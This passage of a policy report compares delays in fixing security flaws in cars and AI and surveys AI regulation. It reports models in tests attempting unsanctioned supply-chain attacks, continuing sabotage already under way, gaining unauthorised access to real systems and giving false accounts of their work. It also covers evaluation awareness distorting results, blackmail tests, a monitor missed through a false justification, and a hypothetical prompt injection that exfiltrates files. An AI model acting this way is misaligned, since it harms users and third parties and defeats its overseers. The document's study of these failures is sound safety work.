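| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
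| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop.

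A simple calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a newer model is no better than Mythos 5 except that it never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share *q* of runs, then

observed attack rate = (1 − *q*) × 60%

To bring the attack rate from 60% down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, *q* would have to be 99.5%. For Opus 5's rate, it would have to be about 98%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects Anthropic's own measurements, which draw on signals inside the model as well as its words. Awareness of a test shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts and 32% of Opus 5's. With *q* at 35%, the formula gives an attack rate of 39%.

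Those audits used different scenarios, and the institute's challenges may have aroused more suspicion. But awareness alone could explain the fall only if it had stopped almost every attack, so better training probably accounts for some of it.

The replay of the original incident is less reassuring. The models took over a task with the attack already under way, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued it. They had apparently become much less likely to start such an attack, but they did not reliably abandon one. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, and the researchers think this may be partly because it was aware of being tested.

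OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% to 7% to 32% over three releases. GPT-5.5's zero was weak evidence of restraint, because the model mostly stopped when it met practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before the model's public release, with the classifiers designed to block such activity turned off. Those classifiers may protect outsiders, but they do not change what the model attempts.

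A model's belief that it is in a simulation is not a good excuse for its behaviour, because the belief can be wrong. Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. OpenAI found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real, models reasoned that they were in a simulation.

### How long the response took

The fastest fixes changed the environments the models ran in. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests and has improved the isolation and monitoring of test systems. These measures don't rely on the model behaving well, much as a mobile carrier's block protected Jeeps whose software still had the flaw.

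Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, about five weeks after the institute identified the incident, and Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.1's training data ran to June 2026, so much of the work had probably begun before the incident, and the five weeks should not be taken as the time needed to retrain a model in response. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the recent incidents had made the company less certain.

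Finding the misbehaviour can take longer than responding to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The seven months before discovery do not count towards adoption lag, and neither do the months in which Volkswagen's data was exposed.

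### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers also check for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can reveal problems that aren't visible in the finished work. The AI Security Institute gave models a history in which they had supposedly already begun sabotage. When the earlier model Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage and continued it, its reasoning contradicted its account of its work in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

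Motivated reasoning weakens this check. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's false justification made the attack look acceptable.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers advised developers not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, because a model may learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied such a penalty in a training run. According to Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, Anthropic had made a related error with Mythos Preview, exposing the written reasoning to the software that calculates rewards in about 8% of training episodes. Developers have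 to avoid such errors in every training run, whereas a car built with a UWB key keeps that protection for life.

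## Which causes of the car industry's delay apply to AI, and which do not?

The slowest stage of the car industry's delay is getting a fix into cars that customers already own. This stage largely disappears when an AI developer runs the model on its own servers, but it remains for open-weight models and, for a year or two, for businesses that stay on an old model version. Unlike carmakers, AI developers often have to invent a defence before they can ship one. Weak incentives and legal risks for outside researchers affect both industries.

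### Getting a fix into products already in use

American owners scrap about 4.5% of vehicles a year, according to S&P Global Mobility. If that rate applied equally to every car, half the cars on the road when a fix first shipped would still be in use 15 years later. Herald Economy attributes the fleet's rising age to expensive new cars and high financing costs. Few owners would pay that much for better security alone.

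Some defences for a hosted model, such as a classifier that screens requests, sit outside the model. Once the developer switches on such a defence for all traffic, it protects every customer, whichever model version they have chosen. In the fleet model, *N* is then zero, and the protected share rises from 0 to 100% at time *L*.

Other defences are trained into the model's parameters, so they arrive as a new version. Many businesses pin their product to one version so that it behaves consistently, and a pinned product gets the new training only when the business switches. The developer can force the switch by retiring the old version. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list.

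| Model version | Version date | Last day of service | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

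If the versions in use are spread evenly in age and every business switches only on the last day, *N* equals the time in service. When versions stay in service for 14 months, half of the pinned products have the new defence seven months after it ships. When they stay for 29 months, that takes about 15 months. For American cars, the same stage takes 13 years.

In June 2025, for example, Anthropic published blackmail tests that Opus 4 failed badly. Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was the first model trained against the fault. Opus 4 stayed in service until 15 June 2026, and Opus 4.1, the last version released before the repair, until 5 August. A business that never switched voluntarily could therefore have used an unrepaired model for 14 months after the tests were published.

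Some customers can keep using an old model for longer. Anthropic's shutdown dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude models that Google manages, because those services set their own. OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated capacity to let them keep a model after its shutdown date.

Notice periods also keep weak versions available after the developer has decided to withdraw them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, though it gave only three months for GPT-4o. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety reasons, whereas a car maker cannot switch off cars that people own.

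AI developers also have a commercial reason to retire old models, whereas a car maker pays almost nothing when an old car stays on the road. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

None of this applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, since they can keep their copy for ever. Companies that host such models for others, however, may replace them quickly. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, typically supports the two or three most recent stable versions and gives 14 days' notice before retiring one.

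How much old versions still in use matter depends on who the victim is. In a prompt injection, the victim is normally the user, who has a reason to install a better version, so the share of protected copies is a fair measure of risk. In deliberate misuse, the attacker chooses the version. If one old copy will help with a weapon, it makes little difference that 99% of users have moved to a safer one. Old open-weight models are worse than old cars in this respect, because a thief has to find a vulnerable car.

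### Robotaxis: quick delivery, unfinished repairs

A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update or restrict all of them, so it resembles an AI developer more than an ordinary car maker. In November 2026 Waymo stopped freeway trips across the United States after its cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes and California had barred them from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

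Waymo then filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand, and the other concerned closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for the first problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed that recall. It had no finished remedy for the second, so it kept the cars off freeways while it worked on one.

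These were driving faults rather than attacks, but they show that fast delivery helps little when the repair itself is hard. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June for a similar fault, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The incidents behind that recall happened in April and May, and by October Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again.

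Waymo's school-bus repair is more troubling because it appeared complete. The company said that by November 2025 it had updated every affected vehicle to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, the road safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Most of the incidents had happened after the update. The update may still have helped, since a growing fleet also meets more school buses. But anyone measuring adoption lag would have counted the repair as finished in November 2025. They might make the same mistake with a retrained language model that passes its test and then misbehaves elsewhere.

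### Suppliers and customers

The PerfektBlue patches took ten months or more to get from the Bluetooth supplier to some of the cars that needed them. AI also has a supply chain, which runs from the model developer, sometimes through a cloud company, to a firm that builds the model into a product such as a customer-service assistant. This chain is usually faster because a change to the developer's servers reaches the product without anyone rebuilding it.

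A fix reaches users more slowly when it comes as a new model version. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. Some customers also have to change their code. For example, newer Claude models reject certain settings that older ones accepted, including "temperature", which controls how random the output is. A firm that relied on an unusual temperature has to change more than the model name.

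Firms that have fine-tuned an OpenAI model, by training it further on their own examples, are harder to move to a newer one. A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can no longer create new fine-tuned models through OpenAI's self-service platform. A firm that depends on a fine-tuned model therefore has a good reason to keep it until it shuts down, even if a newer standard model resists attacks better.

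The supply chains for cars and AI also differ in who does the work of repair. A car maker often could not correct a supplier's software because it had no source code. A firm that builds on a hosted model cannot correct the model either, but it decides which files and tools the model can use, so it is responsible for part of the defence against prompt injection. The model's developer can train it to treat web pages as untrusted, but does not know which of a customer's files must never leave the company.

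### Short messages and computing costs

Engineers know how to let a brake unit recognise a forged command. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a tag, called a message authentication code, from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and sent again. NHTSA recommends these codes, according to *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020).

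Authentication codes are hard to fit into CAN messages. A message carries at most 64 bits of data, while a common full-length code has 128. *CANTO* (2019) describes two ways round this. A car can send each code as a separate message, which doubles the traffic on the bus, or it can shorten the code to 24 bits, as the industry specification AUTOSAR provides, which still takes up 37% of the space for data.

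A 24-bit tag has about 16.8 million possible values. An attacker sending 1,000 random guesses a second would need 4.7 hours on average to get one forged message accepted. That is weak protection by the standards of ordinary computing, but one forged message is rarely enough to control a car, because control units repeat their commands many times a second.

*SoK*, a review by Serag, Tang and colleagues of 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences, describes two further obstacles. The control units have slow processors, and it is hard to manage secret keys among units that share one line. Even so, the review concludes that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests. In one design, a central monitor holds a different key for each unit and checks every tag. When it detects a forgery, it corrupts the message during transmission so that the other units discard it. The units themselves only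 have to tag the messages they send.

The technical limits therefore made protection expensive but not impossible, at least against forged messages. Researchers have paid much less attention to attacks that block messages. Of the papers on defence that Serag and colleagues classified, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages and only five their availability. Newer wiring alone will not solve the problem, because the three newer systems that Serag and colleagues examined share most of CAN's underlying weaknesses.

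For AI, the corresponding limits are computation, response time and wrongly refused requests, and these have been easier to relax. Anthropic cut the extra computation its classifiers need to a small fraction of the earlier amount within a year. The CAN standard, which Bosch released in 1986, limits the length of messages in cars, and a software update to an existing car cannot raise that limit.

However, customers notice AI safeguards more than car safeguards. A driver cannot tell whether the brake commands carry a tag, but a chemistry teacher notices when a chatbot refuses an innocent question. Stronger designs can also make a system less useful. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted text, could not do about one in 12 of the test tasks that an unprotected system could.

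A control unit can be programmed to reject every message that carries a wrong authentication tag. An AI developer can label text from a web page as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it, because training gives the model only a tendency to respect the label. More computing power does not turn that tendency into a fixed rule, so this limit is harder to remove than any in CAN.

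### Who pays for the delay

The maker of a keyless car does not normally pay when thieves steal it. AI developers often do not bear the direct harm from an attack either. A successful prompt injection harms the user, and a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product. Those people cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer model, whereas a car buyer can check whether ADAC managed to open a particular car.

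Customers push harder for some safeguards than for others. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email has good reason to ask how well the agent resists instructions hidden in messages, an attack known as prompt injection. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other people using the AI to develop weapons, especially if those safeguards sometimes block its own staff. Competition should therefore favour defences against prompt injection, but companies can't deploy a defence that hasn't been invented yet.

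Publicity pushes companies in both industries to fix flaws faster. UW CSE's *Wired magazine*, a University of Washington summary of Wired's account of the OnStar case, contrasts the "swift and explosive" impact of the Jeep hack with the silence that followed the equally powerful attack on General Motors. The OnStar researchers had warned federal regulators as well as GM, but the flaw still was not fixed quickly. AI faults are harder to keep quiet because anyone with an account can try a published jailbreak, and millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter them.

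Publicity does less to get faults fixed when users can't see them, such as when an AI model misreports its work during a long task. Outside ratings could help, as they may have done for keyless cars after British insurers began giving vulnerable cars lower ratings in 2019. Buyers of AI systems still rely largely on attack success rates that developers measure on their own products.

### Who finds the flaws

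Outsiders found almost all the published car flaws. They could buy a car, take it apart and keep testing it for years. The main legal obstacle came at publication, when Volkswagen obtained an injunction that helped delay the Megamos Crypto paper by two years.

AI developers find many of the flaws in their own models. This can shorten the delay considerably, because the people who discover a flaw work beside those who train the next model. Anthropic was already releasing models with its broader training against blackmail about six months before it described the method publicly. But the company decides what its staff study and which findings to publish.

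An outside researcher who wants to test a hosted model needs an account, which the developer can close. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had kept the promise. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or protected people who did it in good faith. It proposed that Congress fund bounties for AI safety flaws and create a safe harbour, which would legally protect such research.

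*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes a broader proposal, calling for standard flaw reports with agreed rules for researchers, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and include legal protection, and a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected. The shared system would address a problem that also exists in cars, where the same flaw can appear in many companies' products. Several of the AI providers that the Whisper Leak researchers warned never answered.

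Legal risk may do more harm in AI than it did in the Megamos case. Volkswagen's injunction delayed a paper about a flaw that the researchers had already found and reported. An AI researcher who fears losing their account may never run the test that would find a flaw, and measures of adoption lag don't count flaws that nobody has found.

Retiring AI models creates a smaller problem. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to old models they need for comparisons. A laboratory can still buy a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and check what GM's repair did, but it can't test a hosted model after the developer withdraws it.

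### When nobody has a working fix

The fleet model counts everything before the first protected sale as *L*. Splitting *L* into the invention delay *I* and the shipping delay *S* gives

time until half of the products in use are protected = *I* + *S* + *N*/2

The table applies this to three cases. The car is the earlier example of a defence that needs new hardware. The ranking of instructions is OpenAI's method of training models to resist prompt injection, in a case where customers stay on each version for 29 months.

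| Case | Invention (*I*) | Shipping (*S*) | Replacement (*N*/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware in American cars | 0 | 7 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| Weapons classifiers on a hosted model | 18 months | 4 months | 0 | 22 months |
| Trained ranking of instructions, pinned customers | 19 months | 3 months | about 15 months | about 37 months |

An AI developer that wants to protect people sooner would usually gain more from better research than from a faster release process. Halving the shipping delay for the weapons classifiers would have saved two months, while in the car example it would have protected half of the fleet three and a half years sooner. However, the AI figures cover one developer each, and neither defence stops every attack.

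A new defence is also less likely to solve the problem permanently in AI than in cars. A car that measures the distance to its key by timing its signal can block relay theft, because a thief cannot make the relayed signal travel faster than light. An attacker facing a new classifier, however, can keep rewording a request, and each time a version gets through, developers have to look for another defence.

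### A threat that grows during the wait

Relay equipment has improved since 2011, but a thief who uses it still gets one car. A jailbreak gives an attacker access to whatever the model can do, and models are improving quickly. Anthropic released five more Opus models in the ten months after Opus 4.5. A jailbreak that keeps working on new models becomes more valuable with each release.

A delay of a given length can therefore do more damage in AI. Suppose that the harm an unblocked attack can do each month doubles every *d* months. The total harm over a delay of *T* months is then proportional to

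2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> − 1

If *d* is 12 months, the harm is 2.6 for a delay of 22 months and 11.7 for a delay of 44 months. Doubling the delay therefore multiplies the harm by about four and a half, whereas the harm would only double if the threat were constant. Nobody has measured *d*, and 12 months is just an example, but the calculation shows why two years could be a long delay for AI even though it would be a short one for a car.

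Better models also help defenders, because developers can use them to train classifiers and to search for weaknesses before release. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. An open-weight copy does not become more capable with age, although people can build better tools around it. New open-weight models are the greater concern, because they will be more capable and their developers won't be able to recall them either.

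### Will AI repeat the delay?

Text watermarking is the best evidence that AI safeguards will also be delayed. OpenAI had a usable technique by 2023 and could have delivered it from its own servers, but it waited for a European law. Old products and missing technology therefore don't explain the delay, but OpenAI's surveys had suggested that the tool might drive users away. If a safeguard reduces sales, being able to install it overnight may make little difference. The Federation of American Scientists similarly complained about companies that signed commitments and then did little. These problems, along with the obstacles to outside research and the habit of fixing single examples of a wider fault, make AI look much like the car industry of 2010.

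Stefan Savage's explanation of the OnStar delay does not carry over to AI. He said that car makers lacked abilities that were standard for desktop computers and servers. According to UW CSE's summary, Wired also blamed an unprepared industry more than negligence. The large AI developers already had those abilities when they released their first chatbots. They have shipped working defences within a few months, and Anthropic's retirement schedule removed every model version without its blackmail repair from the company's own platforms in 14 months.

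For hosted models from the leading developers, the second argument is stronger because it explains more of the cases and because the difference in how fixes are delivered is too large for weak incentives to cancel out. The first argument is more convincing for safeguards that annoy paying customers and for companies that ignore reports. Neither is very reassuring about open-weight models, since even a willing developer cannot repair copies already in use.

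### Are cars unusual?

Implanted medical devices suggest that they are not. In 2016 researchers identified a weakness in pacemakers and other heart devices from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. An attacker might have been able to drain the battery or change the heart's pacing. *Adoption of Blockchain in Health Care* reports that the 2017 pacemaker recall covered 465,000 devices in the United States and another 280,000 abroad.

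Replacing the pacemakers would have required surgery, so the company issued software updates instead. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. If every later visit reached another quarter of those still unprotected, the share updated would pass half at the third visit, reaching 58% (1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>). The real figure could be lower, since patients or doctors who decline once may well decline again. Their caution is understandable when an attack seems unlikely and a failed update could stop a pacemaker.

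Earlier medical devices were no easier to update. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined American device recalls from 2002 to 2010. Software was the stated reason for 523 recalls, but only 13 of their notices mentioned an online update. For most of the highest-risk recalls, the manufacturer's staff visited the site or the customer sent the device back. One of the researchers reported a defibrillator flaw to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in July 2011, and the agency took nine months to process the report.

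Fear of liability can slow repairs too. A doctor interviewed for *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)* explained that pacemakers sent data out but did not accept new settings over the internet, because the companies worried that "if their pacemaker is compromised then they could be liable". Leaving out remote control removes a way in for attackers, but a repair then has to wait for a clinic visit.

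When a device cannot take an update, its maker may be able to remove the exposed function. In April 2018 the FDA announced new software for Abbott's implanted defibrillators. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* notes that doctors could switch off radio communication in models too old to accept the update. Waymo took a similar step when it kept its cars off freeways.

The medical device industry's record makes it less likely that the car industry was uniquely careless. Both industries sell long-lived products that can injure people if an update goes wrong, and both have struggled to get fixes to products already in use. A hosted chatbot has neither problem to the same degree, but an AI model built into a car or a medical device would have both.

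### The causes side by side

The last column compares each cause's effect on AI with its effect on cars.

| Cause | Vehicles | AI | Effect on AI's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in use | Half the American fleet takes about 13 years to replace | Hosted: immediate, or 7 to 15 months for pinned versions. Open-weight: no end date | Much shorter if hosted; possibly endless if open-weight |
| Supply chain | Each supplier and car maker must build and test the fix | Server changes pass straight through; new versions need testing by each firm | Usually shorter |
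| Technical limits | 64-bit messages and fixed hardware | Computing cost, response time and wrong refusals | Shorter for cost; longer where the model must learn whom to trust |
| Incentives | Owners and insurers bear most theft losses | Users or outsiders bear much of the harm | Similar; worse where safeguards cost sales |
| Finding flaws | Outsiders can buy and dissect a car | Developers find many flaws; outsiders need access | Shorter for flaws found in-house; unknown for those nobody may test |
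| Working fix | Often known at publication | Often missing, and attackers adapt | Longer |
| Growth of the threat | Slow; the prize is still one car | Rises with each more capable model | Same delay, more harm |

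## Would rules like those for vehicles shorten the delay for AI?

Rules like those for vehicles would probably shorten the delay where a developer has a working defence and is slow to ship it, but not where nobody has invented one. Like R155, the AI laws in force in December 2026 require companies to manage risks and report incidents. They set deadlines for those reports, from 24 hours to 15 days, but none for repairing a published weakness in a general-purpose model. They also do not require official approval before sale, the feature of R155 that car makers noticed most.

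### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a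 developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, will be shut down before then.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each new model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. As under R155, the company first judges its own risks, but unlike a car maker, it can start selling without waiting for the authority to agree.

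The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

The EU has postponed another part of the Act, on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules were due in August 2026. Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products in August 2028. The postponed rules include Article 20, the Act's nearest equivalent to a repair deadline. Under it, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must "immediately" correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

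### AI inside vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars mainly to type approval. Its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle, such as software that triggers braking. Under Articles 107 and 109, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does, the approval authority examines the braking software under existing regulations, including R155.

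A car's voice assistant built on a general-purpose model falls under both sets of rules. If someone publishes a prompt injection that makes the assistant unlock the doors, the car maker must reassess the risk under R155 and answer to the approval authority. The model's developer has its own duties under the AI Act and answers to the Commission. Neither law makes clear which company should repair the fault first, so patches could again be held up between supplier and manufacturer, as they have been in the car industry.

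### California's law and the federal bills

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

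New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will influence AI rules in other states and abroad.

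Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The MONITOR Act comes closest to type approval. A developer would need a licence for each advanced model before releasing it, and independent organisations would do the checking. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

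Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against official standards, even before the companies used those models internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties.

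The US government already influences model releases. An executive order of June 2026 created what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. A company that voluntarily waits for permission is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, except that no law specifies which tests it must pass.

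The table compares R155 with the two laws in force and with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Element | R155 (cars) | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Yes | No; report to the AI Office | No; public report | No; public report |
| Audited risk management | Certificate lasting up to three years | Framework, with outside evaluation in many cases | Published framework, no compulsory audit | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need continuing outside assessment |
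| Incident reports | At least yearly | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Power to withdraw | Authority can withdraw certificate and approvals | Commission can ask for withdrawal, backed by fines | None | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days |
| Products already in use | Most cars sold before the deadlines are exempt | Older models have until August 2027 | Incident reports cover them | Incident reports and orders cover them |

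### A new prompt injection, regime by regime

Suppose researchers publish a new class of prompt injection without warning anyone first. Text hidden in a calendar invitation makes AI agents from several developers send their users' files to a stranger. The attack works on most attempts, but no criminal has used it yet.

In the EU, a developer that signed the Code must consider whether the attack changes its assessment of systemic risk. The Code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Stealing files from individual users does not clearly fit any of them. If the developer concludes that the attack undermines its reasons for calling the model safe enough, it must update its report to the AI Office. The incident deadlines do not apply because nobody has suffered harm. If criminals later used the method for a serious cybersecurity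 breach, the developer would have five days to report it.

SB 53 would probably not require a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a critical safety incident under the state laws generally involves actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. California makes an exception when a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but here an outsider has deceived the model. The developer must still follow its published framework, but it can largely decide whether that framework covers prompt injection, since the law is about catastrophic risks.

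The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no actual harm. One is "loss of control" of a model, which the definitions do not explain. A developer could argue that an agent obeying a stranger is still working as designed, and a regulator could reasonably disagree. If the regulator's reading prevailed, the developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A published demonstration on the researchers' own accounts might or might not count as an incident.

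The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier would report to the developer and the government at least every six months, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections. If the attack appeared at a random time between two six-monthly reports, the next report would be three months away on average. Under the bill, later regulations would set when corrections become compulsory.

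Verifiers would have a good reason to mention the attack. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. R155 gives the organisations that test cars no such incentive. But the bill's incentive applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that leaks calendars or tax returns would rarely meet that threshold.

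Under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, the attack would matter most at the next release, when testers could try it on the new model and the government could block it from being released. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The user whose files were stolen may not count as a third party, but the user's clients would if the files were about them.

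| Regime | Required once the attack is public | Deadline to report it | Deadline to repair it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R155, if the target is a car | Reassess the risk and respond | Next yearly report | "Reasonable timeframe" | National approval authority |
| EU AI Act and Code | Reassess systemic risk | None without a serious incident | None | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Follow own framework | None without a critical incident | None | Emergency services office and attorney general |
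| FRONTIER Act, July text | Follow own framework; verifier assesses the largest developers | 72 hours, if it counts as loss of control | Left to later regulations | Commerce Department and verifier |

R155 sets only a vague deadline, a "reasonable timeframe", but it does oblige the company to respond to the attack. The AI laws in force regulate how a developer assesses catastrophic risks and reports disasters, so a flaw that slightly harms many users can fall outside them. A developer may well repair such a flaw quickly anyway, to keep its customers.

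### The case for approval before release

A sales deadline can push companies to ship a defence they already have. Volkswagen and Porsche stopped selling several models in the EU when R155 became compulsory. AI developers also seem to respond to deadlines, since OpenAI and Anthropic began watermarking text only when the AI Act required it. Neither company needed to invent much, so the law could directly address the cause of the delay.

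Approval rules would also take effect for users much sooner than they do with cars. The Volkswagen Up stayed on sale for 12 years, whereas Anthropic has recently released a new Opus model about every two months. If each release had to pass a test that included newly published attacks, the next test would come about a month after an attack was published, on average. Businesses that stay on old versions would get the improvement when those versions shut down, about a year or two later.

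The check would be most valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The July FRONTIER text partly reflects this by treating the release of a model's parameters as a substantial modification, for which the developer must publish a new report including its risk assessments. But the developer could publish that report on the same day as the parameters, leaving no time for anyone to object.

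Supporters of compulsory checks also doubt that companies will be strict with themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The providers that never answered the Whisper Leak researchers are good evidence for this. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could stop unsafe models and let the rest through.

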